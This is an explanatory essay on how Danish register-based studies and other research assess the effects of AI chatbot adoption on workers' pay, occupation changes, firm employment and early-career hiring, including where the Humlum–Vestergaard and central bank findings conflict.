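In the simplest model of a competitive labor market, a worker who becomes 3 percent more productive through their own efforts should soon earn 3 percent more, because another employer would otherwise make a better offer. Gains that come from the employer's investment should not raise pay in this model. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore find it surprising that workers who adopted chatbots on their own did not earn measurably more. They discuss several possible explanations, none of which they test directly:

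- Workers may overestimate how much time they save. This can't easily be the whole story, because the same workers recognize that their pay has not changed.
- The time saved may go to less valuable work. Futurism quotes Humlum on someone who drafts an email faster with a chatbot: "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?"
- Employees may be in a poor position to ask for a raise if their employer has not endorsed the tool.
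- Workers may accept the same pay because the chatbot makes their job easier or more interesting.

Rigid pay scales are another possible explanation. Collective agreements set most teachers' pay centrally, while nearly all software developers negotiate at their own firm. Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between the two kinds of occupation and concluded that wage rigidity alone cannot explain the result. But this comparison cannot show how much pay-setting rules matter. Teachers save less than 1 percent of their work hours, so they would have little to gain even under flexible pay. Software developers save about 6 percent, but the estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out a pay increase equal to a large part of that amount.

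Employers may also be keeping most of the gains. In an interview reported in *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*, Humlum said there was "definitely a question of who they really accrue to". The researchers would need more recent company accounts to answer it.

### Chatbot users changed occupation more often

Humlum and Vestergaard did find a change in one outcome in the registers, the number of hours each person had worked per month since 2021 in the occupation they held in December 2024. These hours stay steady for someone who has been an IT support specialist throughout, but jump from zero for someone who moved into IT support in 2023.

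By December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation had grown more than non-users' hours, by about 4 percent of a full-time job. That is roughly what we would see if four more people in every hundred had moved into their current occupation since ChatGPT came out. There was no such difference before the launch. The difference was largest for daily users and people with large time savings, and it hardly varied with what employers were doing. It was clearest in IT support and also appeared to some extent among office clerks, but there was no sign of it among teachers and accountants, whose jobs require years of specific education.

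This may be because chatbots help people enter a new occupation by supplying knowledge they lack, or because people who have just changed occupation use chatbots more, as they have more to learn. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge both possibilities, and the formal model in their appendix covers only the second. They also argue that the flat line before the launch points to a real effect, because if chatbot users were simply more restless, they would have switched occupations more often before 2022 too.

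That argument counts against restlessness but not against the second reading, that people who changed jobs in 2023 or 2024 turned to ChatGPT because they were new. The chart would look much the same if they had. The 2023 survey found that workers with less experience were more likely to use ChatGPT. To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know whether people started using a chatbot before or after they changed jobs, and the survey did not record that.

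The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster between November 2022 and December 2024 than those of other Danes employed in both months. These users also moved into occupations with higher average wages and greater exposure to chatbots. But most of the workers they were compared with did not change occupation, and people often do so because the new job pays better, whether or not they use a chatbot. A comparison with non-users who also changed occupation would be more informative, and the paper does not include one.

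### Objections when the paper came out

The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of the first version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper with the comment "Slow takeoff, people, slow takeoff", meaning that AI would change the economy gradually. The result is compatible with that view, but also with a delay followed by rapid change, since both would look the same in records that stop in 2024.

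A commenter on the forum site GreaterWrong objected that Humlum and Vestergaard's paper could only show past changes, while most warnings are about what AI will do soon. The commenter also saw no reason to expect a programmer's salary to have changed much after a year or two of faster coding, since companies still needed the programmer.

Humlum and Vestergaard partly anticipated this objection in the May 2025 version, where they noted that the effect was not growing over time and that even early adopters had gained nothing measurable. They added six months of data in the 2026 revision and found the same result. Their evidence shows that no large effect was building up by the end of 2024, but does not address the commenter's point about the future. Humlum described the period as a "middle phase" in which employers were still working out how to use the tools. In the 2026 version, he and Vestergaard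 also moved closer to the critics by arguing that technology changes how people work well before it changes their pay.

The results for daily users and for people saving more than an hour are the best evidence against the idea that most users used chatbots too rarely for a large average effect, because many of these people would have received a large raise under full pass-through. At 7 percent pass-through, though, even someone who saved 90 minutes every day would have gained only about 1.3 percent.

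The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 may also have been too weak to affect pay. The person who started the forum discussion described an enormous effect on their own work, but some programmers found the tools of little use outside the most popular programming languages. Humlum and Vestergaard show that people who reported large benefits were not paid measurably more, but have no pay data on anyone using a later model.

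## Whether workplaces that adopt AI employ fewer people

Chatbots could change the number of jobs without changing the pay of the people who use them. An employer whose staff get more work done may hire fewer people, or may win more business and hire more. Comparing individual users can't show which happens, because everyone surveyed had a job. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also followed the workplaces, using register data on everyone employed there, including people who had since left.

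### Workplaces that encouraged chatbots

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not, before and after November 2022. Through December 2024, total hours changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out a difference above 2 percent. The share of early-career workers, aged 22 to 25, did not diverge by more than a third of a percentage point. Wage bills did not diverge either.

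Hiring and departures also showed no difference, but this is weaker evidence than the result for total hours because the estimates only rule out effects on monthly rates above 0.5 percent of a workplace's employment. If a workplace hired that much less every month for two years and departures stayed the same, it would end up 12 percent smaller.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for layoffs by following people who had been at the same workplace from January 2021 until ChatGPT came out, even if they later left. Those whose employers went on to encourage chatbot use did not lose hours or leave their occupation more often than the others. Adding training and an enterprise chatbot made no detectable difference to employment either.

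The study could still miss job losses at workplaces that closed their whole customer support team before June 2024, because the researchers sampled only workplaces that employed people in the eleven occupations that month.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the United States had fallen sharply in occupations with high exposure to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard repeated the analysis with Danish register data and found similar declines in several occupations, including software development, law, marketing and IT support.

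They could then check something the American researchers could not, which was whether the young workers had disappeared from the workplaces that adopted chatbots. They had not, at least not to any measurable extent. Humlum and Vestergaard turn this into an upper limit on how much adoption could have contributed:

1. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use.
2. The largest fall in the early-career share compatible with the estimates was about 0.33 percentage points at each of them.
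3. Together they could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points.
4. The share actually fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8 percent.

Adoption therefore explains at most about a quarter of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard call this "a small fraction", which is reasonable for a worst case. But a drop of a third of a percentage point from a starting share of 8 percent is not trivial, because a workplace of constant size would employ about 4 percent fewer young people.

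The limit applies to the eleven occupations together. Of the 34,347 people aged 22 to 25 who worked in them in October 2022, about half were office clerks and only 2,840 were software developers. The separate estimates for each occupation have wide confidence intervals, so there is much weaker evidence that adopting firms did not cause the decline among young developers.

The timing also makes chatbots an incomplete explanation. Frank and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* that exposed jobs were already weakening before the launch. Humlum and Vestergaard also date the American decline from mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. AI may still have made the decline worse later, but the earlier start means that something else contributed to it.

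### What a comparison with non-adopters can miss

All of these estimates compare adopters with non-adopters, so they don't capture employment changes that AI causes equally in both groups. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

A firm might cancel its graduate intake because it hears that chatbots will soon do junior analysts' work, even if it hasn't introduced one. If adopters and non-adopters cut hiring equally for this reason, young people lose jobs because of AI, but comparing the two groups won't reveal the loss. Adopters may also take staff or customers from their competitors, which would make adoption look better for employment than it is.

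Humlum and Vestergaard point out that people who did not use chatbots fared about the same whether or not their employer encouraged use, and that the eleven occupations kept a stable share, around 20 percent, of all hours worked in Denmark. Because that share covers every employer, its stability is good evidence against a collapse, but it could easily miss a smaller decline. If 2 percent of the work in these occupations disappeared, their share would fall from 20 to about 19.7 percent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The total can also stay level while young workers do worse, as happened here.

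They also use a model of the labor market in which adopters affect other firms only if their own productivity or employment changes. With no effect on users' pay, the formula for the change in pay at workplaces that don't encourage chatbots reduces to:

change in pay = E × ΔN / ε

Here E is the share of workplaces that encourage chatbots, ΔN is the difference in employment between these workplaces and the rest, and ε measures how strongly customers respond to prices. The largest fall in employment that the estimates allow is 2 percent. With that figure and an illustrative ε of 3, the result is 0.43 × −2 / 3, or about −0.3 percent. Poaching and competition between firms are therefore unlikely to have hidden a large effect on pay.

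But the model cannot account for canceled graduate intakes. It assumes that chatbots have an effect only when somebody uses them, and that everyone who leaves one group of firms finds work in the other. If all firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, ΔN would be zero, which would wrongly imply that AI had no effect.

Their remaining reply is that hardly any non-users thought chatbots had affected their earnings. However, the question was about pay, and only people with jobs answered it, so the sample left out graduates who never got an offer.

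Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting AI did not drive the fall in early-career jobs, but this does not rule out a role for AI. They accept that hiring freezes in anticipation of AI may partly explain the fall, along with the wider economy.

### The central bank study

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper that Denmark's central bank published in September 2026, found a different result. It studied firms that first reported using AI in 2023. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, these firms' employment was 6 percent below its previous trend two years later and 11 percent below by late 2025.

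The data on adoption come from Statistics Denmark's survey of firms' technology use. The EU's statistical office dropped the questions about AI in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them, so the researchers could tell which firms were new users in 2023. They linked the answers to the same monthly employment register that Humlum and Vestergaard used.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler calculated the expected path by extending each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022. A firm can be below this path and still be growing. They note in *Prompting Change* (2026), slides for a June talk at the Bank of England, that employment had grown among both adopters and non-adopters. The 11 percent shortfall consists mostly of people the firms did not hire.

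The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, whose employment was about 15 percent below its expected path by late 2025. Larger adopters stayed on their expected path but shifted staff out of exposed occupations. Among the smaller firms, the fastest-growing adopters grew as fast as the fastest-growing non-adopters. The gap appeared around the middle of the growth distribution and below, so a few failing companies do not explain the average.

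Bonin and colleagues found little sign of layoffs. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend, and the workforce grew older. Employment was about 25 percent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 percent below in others. The fall was sharper among young people with university degrees.

Wages did not respond to AI adoption. According to the June slides, firms in a competitive labor market have to pay roughly the going rate for an occupation, so if AI lowered that rate everywhere, a comparison between firms would miss it.

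Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A firm that plans to hold down costs might both adopt AI and stop recruiting for that reason. Their estimate also depends on the details of the method. In the June draft, the gap was 8 percent over two years, or about 14 percent after they reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters in size, hours and pay.

Adoption barely affected employment in the economy as a whole, because the adopters that shrank employ too few people. Employment fell in the industries most exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the decline to adoption. The rest occurred because these industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. The two Danish studies agree that most of the weakness in exposed work did not come from adopters doing worse than their peers.

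### Do the two Danish studies conflict?

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Humlum and Vestergaard, March 2026 | Bonin and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment records end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Adopters | Workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 | Firms that first reported using any AI in 2023 |
| Compared with | Workplaces that did not encourage them | Firms reporting no AI use |
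| Coverage | Workplaces with staff in eleven exposed occupations, including the public sector | Firms in the official technology survey |
| Benchmark | Change since November 2022 | Each firm's own 2021–2022 trend |
| Employment result | No difference; effects above 2% ruled out | 6% below path after two years, 11% by late 2025 |

If the effect began in 2025, after Humlum and Vestergaard's records end, that would explain the 11 percent gap but not the 6 percent gap, which dates from roughly the turn of 2024 to 2025. For the months both studies cover, Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a gap above 2 percent, while the other study finds one of up to 6 percent.

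The choice of occupations doesn't explain the difference between the studies' results either. Humlum and Vestergaard chose workplaces with staff in highly exposed jobs, and Bonin and colleagues found the largest declines in those same jobs. The definition of AI probably explains little of the difference too, because text and code generation accounted for nearly all the growth in AI use in the firm survey.

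The comparison groups are a more promising explanation. Many workplaces that did not encourage chatbots still allowed them, and where the employer had taken no initiative, 41 percent of workers had still used one. Suppose that using AI lowers a firm's employment by 6 percent, and that 90 percent of the encouraging workplaces and 50 percent of the others use it. Employment in the two groups would then differ by only 2.4 percent, close to the smallest difference Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out. They also count a workplace as an adopter from November 2022 even if it began encouraging chatbots in 2024.

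Firm size may matter too. Humlum and Vestergaard's sample gives every worker in an occupation about the same chance of an invitation, so large workplaces should count for more. In the central bank study, large adopters did not shrink. Humlum and Vestergaard do not split their main results by firm size. But size is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the June slides show a similar decline when larger firms carry more weight.

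Two analyses of the same data could disagree because they use different benchmarks. For example, employment at an adopter might grow by 5 percent a year in 2021 and 2022 and by 2 percent a year afterwards, while employment at a non-adopter grows by 2 percent throughout. There would be no gap between them in growth since November 2022, but the adopter would fall steadily further below its own earlier trend, to about 8 percent below it by the end of 2025.

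If adopters had been unusually successful just after the pandemic, an ordinary slowdown could look like an effect of AI. Bonin and colleagues show that adopters and non-adopters followed their trends closely before 2023, but they fitted the trends to those same years, which makes the close match less informative. The concentration in exposed occupations is better evidence of an AI effect, because a general slowdown would not produce it unless adopters had also been expanding fastest in those occupations.

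The estimates for late 2024 conflict, but each could be right for the firms and comparisons it covers. Both teams use the same register, so they could check this by applying the trend method to Humlum and Vestergaard's smaller workplaces, or by measuring the firms in the central bank's study from November 2022 without a trend.

In the work described here, neither team tries to reconcile its results with the other's. Humlum and Vestergaard finished their revision six months before the central bank paper appeared. Bonin and colleagues list the Danish survey study as related literature in their slides but don't compare findings. In the introduction to their September paper, they write that the question is largely unanswered because few data sources identify early adopters.

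### Evidence from other countries

Other European studies have mostly found no loss of jobs at firms that adopt AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms and estimated that AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent without reducing employment (*AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment*, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 post on the European Central Bank's blog, Lebastard and Sondermann used a survey of about 5,000 firms. They compared employment trends at firms that did and did not use AI, adjusting for size, age, profitability and other differences, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026).

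Such studies may lack the data to detect a gradual fall in hiring. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with annual company accounts, the confidence bands ran from about −8 to +5 percent, which included both their original result and no effect.

The largest study is *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which covers 41 countries, 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. Chandar also coauthored the American paper on early-career workers. The researchers inferred that a company had adopted AI if it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI, then looked at its affiliates abroad. A parent company's adoption is less likely than an affiliate's own to reflect the affiliate's business conditions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

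Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that junior employees' share of the workforce fell at these affiliates, compared with similar affiliates of other companies. This was mainly because the number of senior employees grew, not because the number of juniors fell, and total employment may have risen slightly. A falling junior share is therefore not enough to show that junior jobs were lost. Humlum and Vestergaard's early-career result is also about a share, so it is ambiguous in the same way, although total hours did not change measurably in their case.

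The multinational results resemble those for large Danish adopters, which changed the mix of their staff without shrinking. These results are compatible with a decline at small firms. Job advertisements are also an uncertain measure of adoption, since a firm can give everyone a chatbot without mentioning it in a vacancy.

### The public debate about jobs

In their summary for RFBerlin, Humlum and Vestergaard discuss their findings alongside two forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 of large-scale displacement of office workers within a few years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected modest productivity gains. The Danish records end before Amodei made his prediction, so they can't be used to test it, but they are evidence against claims that employers that adopted AI had already cut large numbers of jobs by 2024.

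The summary also sensibly advises policymakers to be careful about attributing national trends to AI, but the same caution applies to ruling AI out. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Matt Robinson uses radiologists to explain the weakness of many forecasts. AI has taken over some of their tasks, yet they are in greater demand than ever, so automating a task need not remove the job.

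Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, said in response to its findings that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark", as quoted in Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). She added that people whom adopting firms would otherwise have hired seemed to have found work elsewhere, and that employment could eventually fall or rise. Myllerup's article *Nationalbanken* (2026), in the business newspaper *Børsen*, reported that she would not call the result a sign of AI taking jobs. Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports that 59 percent of Danish firms now use AI. The decline was confined to early adopters in 2023, but it could matter more if later adopters follow the same course.

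### Does work change before employment does?

In the 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard argue that employers first respond to a new technology by reorganizing work, and that pay and employment change later. They connect this to the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021). Firms that adopt a technology with many uses spend time and money on training and new routines. This adds little to measured output at first, so measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. The economist Robert Solow described a similar delay in 1987, when he wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

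The survey fits the early part of the curve. Many of the new tasks involved integrating chatbots into the workplace, and people who saved more time were more likely to have taken on new tasks. But Humlum and Vestergaard don't have recent company accounts, so they cannot observe whether productivity dipped or rose. We would also expect flat pay and employment if chatbots were only modestly useful.

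The J-curve predicts that productivity will eventually rise at firms that made these investments, but not whether they will employ more or fewer people. That depends on how much additional business they win, so either a later fall or a later rise in employment would fit the idea that work changes first.

The central bank's results support part of this account. By late 2025, pay had not changed, employment had changed at smaller adopters, and about half of adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. The timing fits less well, because Bonin and colleagues found that the gap opened in 2023 and widened steadily, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard describe little change at first. Newer company accounts would help explain the gap. If the small adopters sold as much as before with fewer recruits, their productivity rose. If their sales also fell, weaker business may have held back hiring.
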